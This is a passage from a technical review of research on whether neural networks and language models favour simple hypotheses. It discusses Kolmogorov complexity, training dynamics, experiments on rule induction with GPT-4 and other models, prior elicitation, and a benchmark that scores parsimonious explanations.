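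They then tested the networks on tasks outside their training, including fifteen algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On these, the transformers transferred best, though the researchers call the gain only a small increase in accuracy. On Markov sources with variable memory, LSTMs transferred best. The baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly, which a network could beat by noticing repeats and frequencies. The transfer results therefore show that networks learn some reusable patterns from random programs, but not that they favour shorter programs on unfamiliar tasks.

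The choice of programs also matters. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers skewed the sampling and obtained 137 times as many interesting ones. They prove that the skewed data still correspond to a Solomonoff prior, but one for a different universal machine. In sequences of only 256 symbols, the choice of machine may determine which program counts as simpler. Networks trained on differently sampled programs could therefore learn different "universal" preferences.

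The same issue arises with ordinary text, where the data are less controlled. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that people write the text language models are trained on, so it suits human tasks far better than random programs do. If simple rules are common in text, next-token training will favour them. But the rules common in text are not necessarily the short ones in any particular programming language.

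### Strategies that compete during training

The training mixture alone can't explain a network's behaviour, because that behaviour may change during training on the same mixture. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models such changes as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is.

One task uses D urns, each containing coloured balls in its own proportions. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn with replacement from one urn, and the network predicts the next colour. It could learn either of two strategies. A memorising predictor stores the proportions in the D urns and works out which urn the draws probably came from. A generalising predictor allows for any proportions, not just those in the D urns, and estimates them by counting colours.

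Suppose there are two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%, and the first eight draws are all red. The memorising predictor is almost certain that the draws come from the first urn, so it gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. A generalising predictor with a uniform prior over proportions gives it a 90% chance. Both are exact Bayesian predictors, but they have different priors.

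Memorising gives a lower loss on the training sequences, because those sequences really do come from the D urns. It is also more complex, since it has to store every urn. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as if it were Bayesian inference between the two strategies, and give each strategy Q the prior

p(Q) ∝ 2^(−K(Q)^β)

They estimate K(Q) by writing the strategy as code, together with the data it needs, compressing both with several programs and taking the smallest result. The exponent β accounts for the difference between the length of a program and the complexity of implementing it in a transformer. At β = 1, each extra bit halves the prior, as in Solomonoff's scheme. Smaller values weaken the penalty. If the strategies took 10,000 and 1,000 bits, their penalties would differ by 9,000 bits at β = 1 but only about 68 bits at β = 0.5.

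After N training steps on D tasks, the log posterior odds of memorising over generalising are

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) [L_G − L_M] − ln 2 × [K_M^β − K_G^β]

Here L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training sequences, and K_G and K_M are their respective complexities. The constant α reflects the power law by which loss usually falls during training, so evidence accumulates more slowly than the number of steps. The constant γ sets the scale. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorising predictor.

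Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network should generalise. As N grows, the lower loss of memorising eventually outweighs its complexity. With few tasks, this happens almost at once. With an intermediate number, the network first generalises and later memorises, which earlier researchers had observed and called transient generalisation. With very many tasks, memorising is much more complex than generalising and their losses are close, so the switch may come too late to observe.

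Setting η to zero gives the time of the change:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, the outer exponent would be 2, and doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time. The formula therefore predicts that the time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in the urn task, although the last two changes they observed departed from the predicted curve. They attribute this to their learning-rate schedule.

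They fitted the three constants α, β and γ to the outputs of trained transformers, then checked the formula on other combinations of N and D. They did this for urns, linear regression and a classification task, varying network width, context length and task dimension. Over 72 such comparisons, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression outputs on average, agreed with the networks on 92% of classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' urn predictions. This is an impressive fit for a formula that has three fitted constants and doesn't use the networks' weights.

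The fit is good evidence that something that grows with the number of stored tasks delays memorisation, but weaker evidence that it is Kolmogorov complexity. Storing many urns may simply take longer, even if training doesn't favour short programs as such. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues derived a fairly similar formula from a complexity measure that depends on the architecture. Wurgaft and colleagues also describe their own assumption about how program length relates to complexity in a transformer as a crucial limitation.

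The fitted β also falls as the network's hidden layers widen, and wider networks memorise more. So β partly measures how much a network can store easily. If the trend continued at larger scales, bigger models would penalise complex strategies less.

### Random weights and simple functions

Some of the bias towards simple functions may exist before training starts. In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues gave a small network random weights many times and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs it computed each time. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, so if each had been equally likely, no feasible sample would have contained any function twice. But some functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

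A single artificial neuron with two binary inputs shows how this can happen. It outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where w₁, w₂ and b are each −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 16 make the neuron give the same answer whatever the input. One setting computes "both", one computes "either", and none computes exclusive-or. Choosing settings at random therefore favours constant functions.

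Bhattamishra and colleagues extended the comparison to transformers and LSTMs in 2022. With random weights, transformers tended to compute functions of lower sensitivity than LSTMs. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended with less sensitive functions. When the true function depended on only a few of the inputs, transformers generalised almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, whereas LSTMs fitted the errors and generalised poorly. Because both were trained on the same data with the same objective, this is good evidence of an architectural difference. But low sensitivity is only one kind of simplicity, and transformers' results on other tasks suggest that the choice of measure matters a lot.

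### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for certain networks the smallest possible weights correspond closely to the shortest possible program. The networks apply one transformer layer repeatedly and have memory that grows as they run, so they can carry out any computation. Their weights are multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. If ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' sizes, then for functions f of growing complexity

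min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the minimum runs over all networks that compute f, and "∼" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The proof counts non-zero weights. Each one adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a small norm allows few of them. A network with k non-zero weights can be described by listing their positions, which takes about k log₂ k bits, so a function of complexity K needs at least about K / log₂ K non-zero weights. To show that this many is enough, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. For a million-bit program, the formula gives a norm equal to that of about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

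The best possible solution under weight decay therefore compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code, provided that the strength of the decay suits the complexity of the task. But the theorem doesn't show that training finds this solution, and it doesn't cover ordinary transformers, which have a fixed number of layers.

Musat also asked whether random weights in these looped networks would favour short programs, and got partly negative results. As networks with independently drawn weights grow, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost none of the networks ever output anything. So the theorem about the smallest network doesn't extend easily to random ones, although Musat cites positive findings for networks without loops.

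*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* shows how far training can fall short of the best solution. The paper adds the description length of the weights to the usual loss, and proves that the best solution under a family of such objectives approaches optimal compression as the networks grow. The researchers tested one of these objectives on parity. They trained two transformers from random weights, one with the ordinary objective and one with the new one, and compared them with a transformer whose weights they had compiled by hand from a short symbolic program.

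All three networks classified the training strings perfectly. On longer strings, the ordinary network was right 56.4% of the time, the network trained on description length 60.4%, and the hand-built network 100%. Guessing would give about 50%. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* reports that the hand-built network's weights take about 870 bits to describe, against 2.8 million for the network trained from a random start. The objective favoured the simple solution, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but the optimiser didn't find it.

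Training a smaller network on a simpler task suggested one cause. The objective gives weights a shorter description when they cluster tightly around a few shared values. During training, the clusters merged into a single broad one, which removed most of that reduction in length.

### One rule for every length

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary training using a family of tasks that includes parity. The network reads a list of numbers and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by m, so parity is the case m = 2. One short rule, keeping a running total and adding each new number to it, works for lists of every length. If training found the shortest program that fits the data, the network would use this rule for all lengths instead of learning a separate method for each.

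Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn the task. They counted a set as large enough if at least one of fifteen training runs reached a near-zero loss on held-out lists. They report more than 200,000 runs in total. The test lists had the same distribution of lengths as the training lists, so unfamiliar lengths can't explain the failures.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers learned the task fairly efficiently at a single length but needed much more data when lengths varied. Training transformers on one length barely helped them at other lengths and sometimes made them worse. Recurrent networks applied what they learned at one length to others. When the training data gave only the final answer, transformers failed on all but the easiest versions of the task, while single-layer recurrent networks learned many harder ones.

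The number of examples needed depended on the form of the answer. With m = 5 and lists of up to 20 numbers, transformers needed about 1,700 examples when they could write out all the partial sums after reading the list, but 2 million when they had to give each partial sum as each number arrived. This is probably because a transformer writing out the sums can read its previous result and add one number to it, which is the short rule. Recurrent networks did better with the second format, probably because the first required them to remember the whole list before writing.

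These results qualify the finding by Bhattamishra and colleagues that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than recurrent networks. That was true by their measure, but on running totals recurrent networks have the stronger bias. The two findings are compatible because parity has the highest possible sensitivity but a very short description. Transformers seem to favour functions whose output changes little when one input changes, which can bias them against a function that a short program could compute.

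In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the main non-linear functions in a transformer with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. The data and objective stayed the same, so any difference came from the architecture. The new networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. On other algorithmic tasks, the tuned designs helped little, except on close relatives such as addition with the digits reversed, and many did worse than a standard transformer. For language and computer code, the gains were smaller but carried over better between datasets.

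Teney and colleagues found that designs tuned on one short algorithm were too specialised to help with others, which suggests that architectures do not differ mainly in how strongly they favour short programs. However, they measured how networks learn a task by training their weights, and did not test them on prompts that fit both a simple and a complex rule.

### From the weights to the prompt

A network's trained weights define a function from contexts to predictions. Training may favour simple functions of this kind without producing one that favours simple hypotheses. For example, two predictors could both weigh Markov chains of orders 1 to 10, one giving order s a prior proportional to 2^−s and the other a prior proportional to 2^s. The second favours complex chains, but as programs the two differ by a minus sign. Their Kolmogorov complexities are nearly equal, so a training process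 biased towards short programs would barely favour either, and the result would depend on the training data.

A bias towards simpler strategies during training can even work against the automatic Occam penalty in context. In the urn task, this bias gives the network the more flexible hypothesis class, because the generalising predictor is the shorter program but allows for every possible mixture of colours. The memorising predictor allows for only D mixtures, and the Occam penalty would normally favour this smaller class for draws from a training urn.

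In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the weight on memorising depends on N and D but not on the context, so a preference formed in training can also differ from a judgement about the prompt. In the example of the urns with 80% and 20% red balls, if training has left the two strategies with equal weight and the first thirty draws are all red, the memorising predictor gives red 80% and the generalising predictor gives it 31/32. The formula predicts their average, about 88%. An ideal learner that started with equal odds on the two strategies would treat the draws as evidence favouring the generalising predictor by about 52 to 1, and would give red nearly 97%. Wurgaft and colleagues tested their formula on sequences from the training tasks, where such a run is very unlikely, so how their networks would respond to one is an open question.

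A bias in the weights can affect predictions more on contexts that the training mixture doesn't cover. The training loss doesn't directly constrain predictions there, so the architecture and the learning process help determine them. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest, for example, that a network might handle a new kind of task if it tends to recombine parts of tasks it already knows. The small transformers trained only on order-3 chains showed no preference for the simpler order when given order-1 contexts. The low-sensitivity bias that Bhattamishra and colleagues studied did affect what transformers predicted for unseen inputs, but those transformers were learning a single function in their weights.

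## Testing pretrained models on rules and concepts

Nobody knows the training mixture of a pretrained language model as an experimenter knows that of a small transformer, because even the full training text doesn't come sorted into tasks with known frequencies. A tester therefore has no reference predictor, and can only choose two hypotheses and find out which one the model follows when the examples fit both. The procedure has four steps:

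1. Choose a simple rule and a complex rule, using a complexity measure fixed in advance.
2. Show the model labelled examples on which the two rules agree.
3. Ask for the label of a new input on which they disagree.
4. In separate prompts, show examples that fit only the complex rule, and check that the model then follows it.

Without step 4, a model that can't learn the complex rule would look like one that prefers the simple rule.

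The query has two possible answers, and many rules may produce each one. Suppose the inputs are five-bit strings and the prompt labels sixteen of the 32 possible strings. Then 2¹⁶, or 65,536, functions fit the examples, and half of them give each label on any unseen string. A learner that weighted all these functions equally would have no basis for choosing. If a model consistently gives one answer, the functions that produce it must have more total weight, but the tester's chosen rule is only one of them.

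### Copying a bit or taking a majority

Deora and colleagues tried this design on GPT-4 with strings of five, six or seven bits. Under the simple rule, a string's label was its first bit, while under the complex rule it was the majority value of three bits, whose positions the researchers drew at random for each prompt. When every example fitted both rules, GPT-4's answers to the query matched the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority. The results come from 50 prompts, which is enough to detect a strong preference but not to measure it closely, since a rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

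The ranking of these two rules is fairly secure. Copying a bit takes no logical operators, so no choice of operators can make the majority rule shorter. Copying also has lower sensitivity on five-bit strings, at 0.2 compared with 0.3 for the majority rule.

The check on the complex rule doesn't establish that GPT-4 could learn the majority rule, so the model's answers to the ambiguous prompts might reflect an inability to find it. As Deora and colleagues describe the check, the examples and the query were all strings whose majority differs from their first bit. Every label was therefore the opposite of the first bit, and a model could answer every query correctly by inverting that bit, without computing a majority. A better check would mix strings on which the rules agree with strings on which they disagree, so that neither copying nor inverting the first bit fits all the labels.

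The first position may also stand out for reasons unrelated to simplicity, since it is the easiest to locate. Copying the fourth bit takes no more operators than copying the first, so a tester could change which bit is copied and see whether the preference remains.

Similarity between strings could also contribute. Suppose a prompt shows all sixteen five-bit strings on which the rules agree. For three quarters of the remaining strings, three of the examples differ by a single bit, of which two have the label predicted by copying and one has the label predicted by the majority rule. A predictor that takes a vote among the most similar examples would therefore give the same answer as copying on those strings, without using either rule. The experiment also used only one kind of rule pair, so it can't show whether GPT-4 generally favoured rules with fewer operators.

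### Features of ordinary text

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) used a similar design with ordinary text. In one task, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. The researchers gave the model sixteen such examples, then asked it to label texts where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. They tested a base version of GPT-3 and a version tuned to follow instructions, using 1,200 test texts for each pair of features.

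Both versions generally favoured sentiment over topic, length, final punctuation, capital letters and the presence of a word such as "food". A preference for shorter programs would predict the opposite, because one line of code can check whether a review ends in an exclamation mark, while recognising sentiment takes at least a long list of words. The preference for sentiment makes more sense as a result of training, since people who label reviews usually care about sentiment and rarely about punctuation.

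Results for other tasks also suggest that training affects which features a model uses. When asked whether one sentence follows from another, or to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage, the base model tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the two texts shared words, while the instruction-tuned model relied on the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the model to similar tasks. On comments labelled for toxicity, neither model showed a clear preference.

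The researchers also added examples that only one of the two features could explain. On average, this raised agreement with the intended feature by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the feature. Yet the instruction-tuned model kept following sentiment even when the evidence favoured features such as punctuation. For an ideal learner that expected 5% of labels to be wrong, each example that fitted punctuation and contradicted sentiment would provide log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, of evidence for punctuation over sentiment. Five such examples would outweigh prior odds of a million to one. A model that still follows sentiment after several of them either has an extremely strong prior or isn't weighing the evidence as a Bayesian learner would.

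In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) suggest how models might choose features without comparing rules. They gave five base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, lists of four words from the same category, such as sports. The lists raised the probability of other words from the category more than of words outside it. The researchers then measured how the earlier words in a list changed the model's internal representation of the last word, and tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' initial representations.

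A single linear transformation, fitted to many lists, predicted the change well. In most layers, its accuracy on new lists from familiar categories was more than 80% of the maximum that word-order effects allow. A pure rotation, which cannot strengthen some features relative to others, did much worse. A non-linear method that could adapt to each list did no better. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the models have learned which features usually matter when words have something in common, and apply much the same weights to every list. Being a bird is usually a relevant feature, for example, unlike having a vowel as the second letter.

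If this is right, a model may ignore a rule about second letters because such features have seldom been useful, regardless of the rule's length. That would be a preference between hypotheses, but not a complexity penalty. The account could explain why GPT-3 followed sentiment, although Lepori and colleagues tested the account only on lists of words, most of them from familiar categories. It is less clear how the account would extend to a rule such as the majority of three bits, where the relevant positions change from one prompt to the next.

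### Accuracy on concepts with more operators

Wang and colleagues tested whether models label new cases less accurately as the true rule becomes more complex. Each prompt introduced the invented word "bnik" through ten positive and ten negative examples. Each example gave the total number of objects, the number Alice has, and whether she has bnik of them. The researchers sampled 18 concepts for each number of operators in the rule, from one to five.

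Average accuracy fell from 83% with one operator to 66% with five for Gemma 2 9B, and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2 72B. All four models showed a strong negative correlation between complexity and average accuracy:

| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.961 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.898 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2 7B | −0.884 | 0.046 |
| Qwen2 72B | −0.854 | 0.065 |

Each correlation rests on only five points, the average accuracies of the five classes. Averaging over 18 concepts removes most of the variation within a class, so the correlations measure how steadily the averages decline, not how well the number of operators predicts accuracy on a single concept. Wang and colleagues used only one prompt template. They also point out that allowing more fractions might give some concepts shorter formulas.

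They interpret the decline as a bias towards simplicity, but a learner with no such bias could also do worse on complex concepts, because the same number of examples leaves more cases undecided. This can happen even if the learner already knows whether the rule has the form "more than c" or "between c and d". For "more than c", the examples leave a new positive case undecided only if it lies closer to the boundary than all ten positive examples. Ignoring ties, each of the eleven positive cases is equally likely to be the closest, so the probability is 1/11, or 9%. An interval has two boundaries, which doubles the probability to 18%. Roughly the same holds for negative cases. If the learner guessed half the undecided cases correctly, its accuracy would be about 4.5 percentage points lower for intervals.

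A model may also find the right rule but apply it badly. Suppose a model performs each operation correctly 96% of the time, and any mistake spoils the answer. Its accuracy would fall from 96% on rules with one operator to 82% on rules with five. This decline would be almost as large as Qwen2 72B's, even if the hypothetical model had no preference between rules.

### Difficulty in people

Wang and colleagues compare their finding with a well-known result about people. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, used drawings of "amoebas" that differed in three or four yes-or-no features. For each concept, participants saw every possible amoeba, sorted into examples and non-examples, for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified them all from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of concept and measured the complexity of each by counting how many times features appear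 in its shortest formula.

Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled positive, even though a concept and its opposite are equally complex. Together, complexity and which group was labelled positive explained about half of the variance.

Participants had already seen every amoeba with its label, so they never had to choose between rules that made different predictions. The experiment therefore measured how hard concepts are to grasp and remember. A later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, suggests that people may infer the simplest category consistent with the examples, but its main finding is again that more complex concepts are harder to learn. These results are consistent with a preference for simple rules, but they don't show which rule a person would choose when two fit the examples.

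Even as a result about difficulty, Feldman's law depends on finding the shortest formulas. He argued that his measure exactly predicts a classic ranking of six concept types by difficulty, with complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. Vigo (2006) found that some of these values were too high and that the corrected values no longer predict the ranking. One error is easy to verify. Feldman's formula for the third type is

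(NOT a AND NOT (b AND c)) OR (a AND NOT b AND c)

which mentions features six times. The formula (NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c) picks out the same objects with four mentions. This puts the third type level with the second, which people find easier.

### Separating execution from inference

To find out whether a model has trouble inferring a rule or applying it, a tester can present each concept in two prompts with the same examples and query. One prompt refers to the concept by an invented word, so the model must infer the rule from the examples, and the other states the rule in plain English. If accuracy falls equally with complexity in both versions, the model has trouble applying the rules. If it falls only when the rule is unstated, the model has trouble inferring them. The tester should also calculate how accurate an unbiased ideal learner would be, since the examples may not be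 enough to identify some complex rules.

A model that has trouble inferring complex rules may still have no preference for simple ones. To test for a preference, researchers can return to ambiguous examples, which fit both a simple rule and a complex one, and use only pairs of rules that the model applies equally well when told them and learns equally well from examples that fit just one of the two.

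Wang (2025), in *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning*, carried out the comparison between hidden and stated rules. The rules were "more than p" and "less than p" of some objects, for several fractions p. The hidden version asked whether Alice has "the desired quantity", and the stated version replaced this phrase with the rule. These are the accuracies for p = 1/2, in per cent:

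| Model | More than half, hidden | Less than half, hidden | More than half, stated | Less than half, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 77.2 | 41.8 | 84.2 | 77.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 90.6 | 44.2 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| K2 65B | 92.8 | 78.4 | 94.2 | 92.8 |

For OLMo 2 32B, stating the rule reduced the gap between "more than half" and "less than half" from 46 points to 2. The model could apply "less than half" but failed to infer it from twenty examples. Both rules have the same number of operators, so operator counts predict no gap. Wang suggests that "less than" contains a hidden negation, and cites studies in which people took longer to process such expressions. But logic alone doesn't make either rule more basic, since "more than half" is also the negation of "at most half".

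Both OLMo models scored below 50% on the hidden "less than half" rule. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the queries, so guessing or always giving the same answer would score about 50%. A model scores reliably below that only if it tends to answer "yes" for the larger shares, the reverse of the rule. The wording may have encouraged this, because someone who has the desired quantity of something usually has enough of it. An invented word such as "bnik" would avoid the problem.

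The 46-point gap between two equally long rules is nearly three times the decline that Wang and colleagues found between one and five operators. The models differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a tester should balance "more than" and "less than" across levels of complexity. Otherwise, an effect of the comparison's direction could be mistaken for an effect of the number of operators.

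*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested ten language models on a much wider set of 112 rules. The models labelled sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and received the correct labels after each set. For 34 of the rules, an object's label depended only on its own features. The other 78 could also require comparisons with the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object".

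Over the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly under the simpler kind of rule and 73.7% under the more complex kind. People scored 93.2% and 79.2%. GPT-2, a much weaker model tested on shorter sequences, scored 70.3% and 70.9%. GPT-2 had learned few rules of either kind, so its accuracy had little room to drop on the complex ones, and the lack of a gap doesn't show that it treated both kinds equally. A larger drop in accuracy can therefore come from greater ability as well as from a stronger preference for simplicity.

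Newer models might give different results. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are from earlier generations, and most of these experiments had the model give its label immediately. A model that first writes out its reasoning can propose several rules and check each one against the examples. This would probably reduce mistakes in applying the rules, but the model would still have to choose if more than one rule fit the examples.

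### Eliciting a prior

If a model has a prior that favours simple hypotheses, it may show signs of that prior before it sees any evidence. The most direct test is to leave out the examples. In the GPT-4 experiment, a tester could ask for the label of a bit string without first giving any labelled strings. If the model already tended to answer with the first bit, some of its apparent preference for copying would have been there before the examples. A tester could also ask the model to generate many number sequences or rules and count how often simple ones occur.

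In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues measured the probabilities that GPT-3 models assign to number sequences of known complexity. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and integer division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They listed all the small formulas to find the shortest one for each sequence. They gave each model 30 number tokens of a sequence and recorded the total probability it assigned to them.

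This probability fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's prior. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than the smallest did. But complex sequences may simply leave more to learn, as with the networks trained on random programs. Each digit that a model can't work out can lower a sequence's log probability by about 3.3 bits, so twenty such digits could lower it by 66 bits even without an initial preference for simple rules. Simple sequences are probably also more common in ordinary text. Comparing two continuations of an ambiguous opening would come closer to testing for a preference.

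Goldblum and colleagues also generated ten-item binary sequences from GPT-2 networks with random weights. These untrained networks were exponentially more likely to produce sequences with a short repeating pattern, and trained GPT-2 models favoured them even more. Tests with bit strings may therefore detect a tendency to repeat that exists before training on text.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a method from psychology in which each of a model's answers is used to generate the next question. To study GPT-4's beliefs about lifespans, they told it a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again. After enough rounds, the predictions should follow GPT-4's prior over lifespans, whatever the starting age.

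The reason is a property of Bayes' theorem. Suppose the current hypothesis h is a draw from the prior. The experimenter generates data d from it, and the learner then draws a new hypothesis h′ from its posterior. The distribution of h′ is

Σ_d Σ_h P(h′ | d) P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

which is the prior again. Repeating the process normally brings other starting distributions closer to the prior as well.

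The chain can only move between hypotheses if the data leave some doubt about which one produced them. If doubling and n² − n + 2 are the only hypotheses, the first three numbers fit both, so each new draw follows the prior. With four numbers, the data always identify the rule, so the chain stays with the one it started with.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds in each experiment. In one experiment, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and estimated the coin's probability of heads, and the researchers used that estimate to generate the next ten flips. The estimates gradually collected near 0 and 1. If they reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior favours coins that almost always land on the same side, which could be interpreted as an expectation of regularity.

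The argument assumes, however, that the model draws its answers at random from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines this kind of experiment and distinguishes random from deterministic ways of answering. In the coin experiment, a learner that always reported the observed frequency would also produce estimates that cluster near 0 and 1, without sampling from any posterior. Once ten flips all came up heads, it would report 100%, and every later flip would be heads. With ten flips per round, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of heads, would shrink by a tenth each round, to 28% of its starting value after twelve rounds. The clustering is therefore weak evidence of a prior.

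In an experiment that bears more directly on simplicity, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 to estimate how strongly a protein and other background causes affect a gene. They compared its judgements with those of Bayesian models that used three different priors: a uniform prior, one elicited by the iterated procedure, and one that favoured a few strong causes, an assumption that psychologists have justified by appeal to simplicity. The simplicity prior fitted worst in all four comparisons. For causes that promote an effect, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior and 0.86 for the elicited prior.

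This is evidence against one simplicity prior at one strength, which Zhu and Griffiths fixed at a value estimated from people. The prior becomes uniform at a strength of zero, so if they had fitted the strength to GPT-4, the simplicity prior could have done at least as well as the uniform prior.

A prior elicited from a language model by one method may also differ from the prior that shapes its predictions from examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a check that fits the parameters of a specified type of model to the language model's in-context predictions, then compares the distribution of those parameters with the elicited prior. A similar check would work for simple and complex rules. If both rules fit the examples perfectly, the language model's predictions should favour the simple one by the same odds as before it saw the examples.

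## Judging the explanations that models write out

The labels a model gives may not match the rule it writes out. Suppose a prompt labels every blue or green circle yes and every triangle and rectangle no, and includes no yellow circles. Both "circle" and "blue or green circle" fit these labels. A model might label a new yellow circle yes, as the shorter rule requires, but write "blue or green circle" when asked for its rule. Or it might write "circle" and then label the yellow circle no. Deora and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels followed the simpler of two Boolean rules, but that finding doesn't show which rule GPT-4 would have written.

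Written rules are useful evidence because a few correct predictions don't show that a model has any rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms coloured grids. Qwen3.5-27B got 63% of the test grids right, but even the best model solved all ten test grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

### Explaining observations with few hypotheses

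Sun and Saparov (2025) built the benchmark INABHYD in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* to test whether models write the simplest explanation. Its questions describe fictional worlds with invented categories, so models can't rely on memorised facts. In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The model must write hypotheses that explain why. The simplest answer is "dalpists are rainy". A model could also write "rompuses are rainy", "sarpers are rainy" and "Jerry is rainy", which explains everything but takes three hypotheses.

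A program generates each question by building a tree of categories with properties and members, then hiding one or more facts. A hidden fact may give a category's property, put an individual in a category, or put one category inside another. The program then adds observations from which a model can infer the hidden facts. A tree of height 1 has a single category, and taller trees add levels of subcategories. Sun and Saparov used 100 questions in each setting. The 2026 version of their paper covers seven models, including the reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3.

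They score answers in three ways. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that exactly match the hidden facts, which the benchmark treats as the simplest explanation. The quality score gives partial credit. If n(h) is the number of times a hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations, H is the model's set of hypotheses and H* is the simplest set, then

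q(H) = (average of n(h) over H) / (average of n(h) over H*)

An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero. Sun and Saparov give an example with familiar animals, in which three hypotheses are enough but the answer contains five:

| Simplest set | Uses | Answer | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 | Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 | All mammals are hairy | 3 |
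| All rodents are mammals | 3 | All rats are mammals | 2 |
| | | All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| | | All cats are hairy | 1 |
| Average | 3 | Average | 2 |

The quality is 2/3, or 0.67. The answer has two faults. It splits rodents into rats and squirrels, and it adds a rule about cats that the rule about mammals already covers. Without the rule about cats, the average would be 9/4 and the quality 0.75. If the answer restated each observation as its own hypothesis, each hypothesis would be used once and the quality would be only 0.33.

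The score depends on the number of hypotheses, not their wording, so "all rats are mammals" and "each rat is a mammal" count the same. In minimum description length (MDL) terms, every hypothesis takes about the same number of bits to encode, and observations that follow from the hypotheses need no extra bits. Sun and Saparov justify the score by assuming an explicit simplicity prior, which gives higher probability to theories with fewer axioms.

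The smallest set of hypotheses may not always be the best answer. "Dalpists are rainy" makes a claim about gergits, although the question mentions no rainy gergit. The three narrower hypotheses avoid that claim. A cautious reasoner might prefer them, but the score would count this caution as a failure of parsimony.

Sun and Saparov also compared the quality score with human judgements. Three annotators chose among three candidate answers to each of 100 questions, and the score matched the majority choice 79% of the time. A rule based on length matched it 51% of the time, and random choice would match it 33% of the time. Sun and Saparov told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses, so the result shows that the score captures what people recognise as concise, but not that people would prefer such answers without the instruction.

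### More hypotheses than necessary

When one fact was hidden in a height-1 tree, every model had weak and strong accuracy above 80%. This is only slight evidence that the models prefer simple hypotheses, because a tree with one category offers few alternatives to the right answer apart from restating the observations. Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew taller. At height 4, Gemma 3 27B still explained the observations in nearly half of the questions about an individual's category, but in only about 10% of those about one category belonging to another. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can answer questions about an individual's category by searching for a category with a matching property, without understanding the tree.

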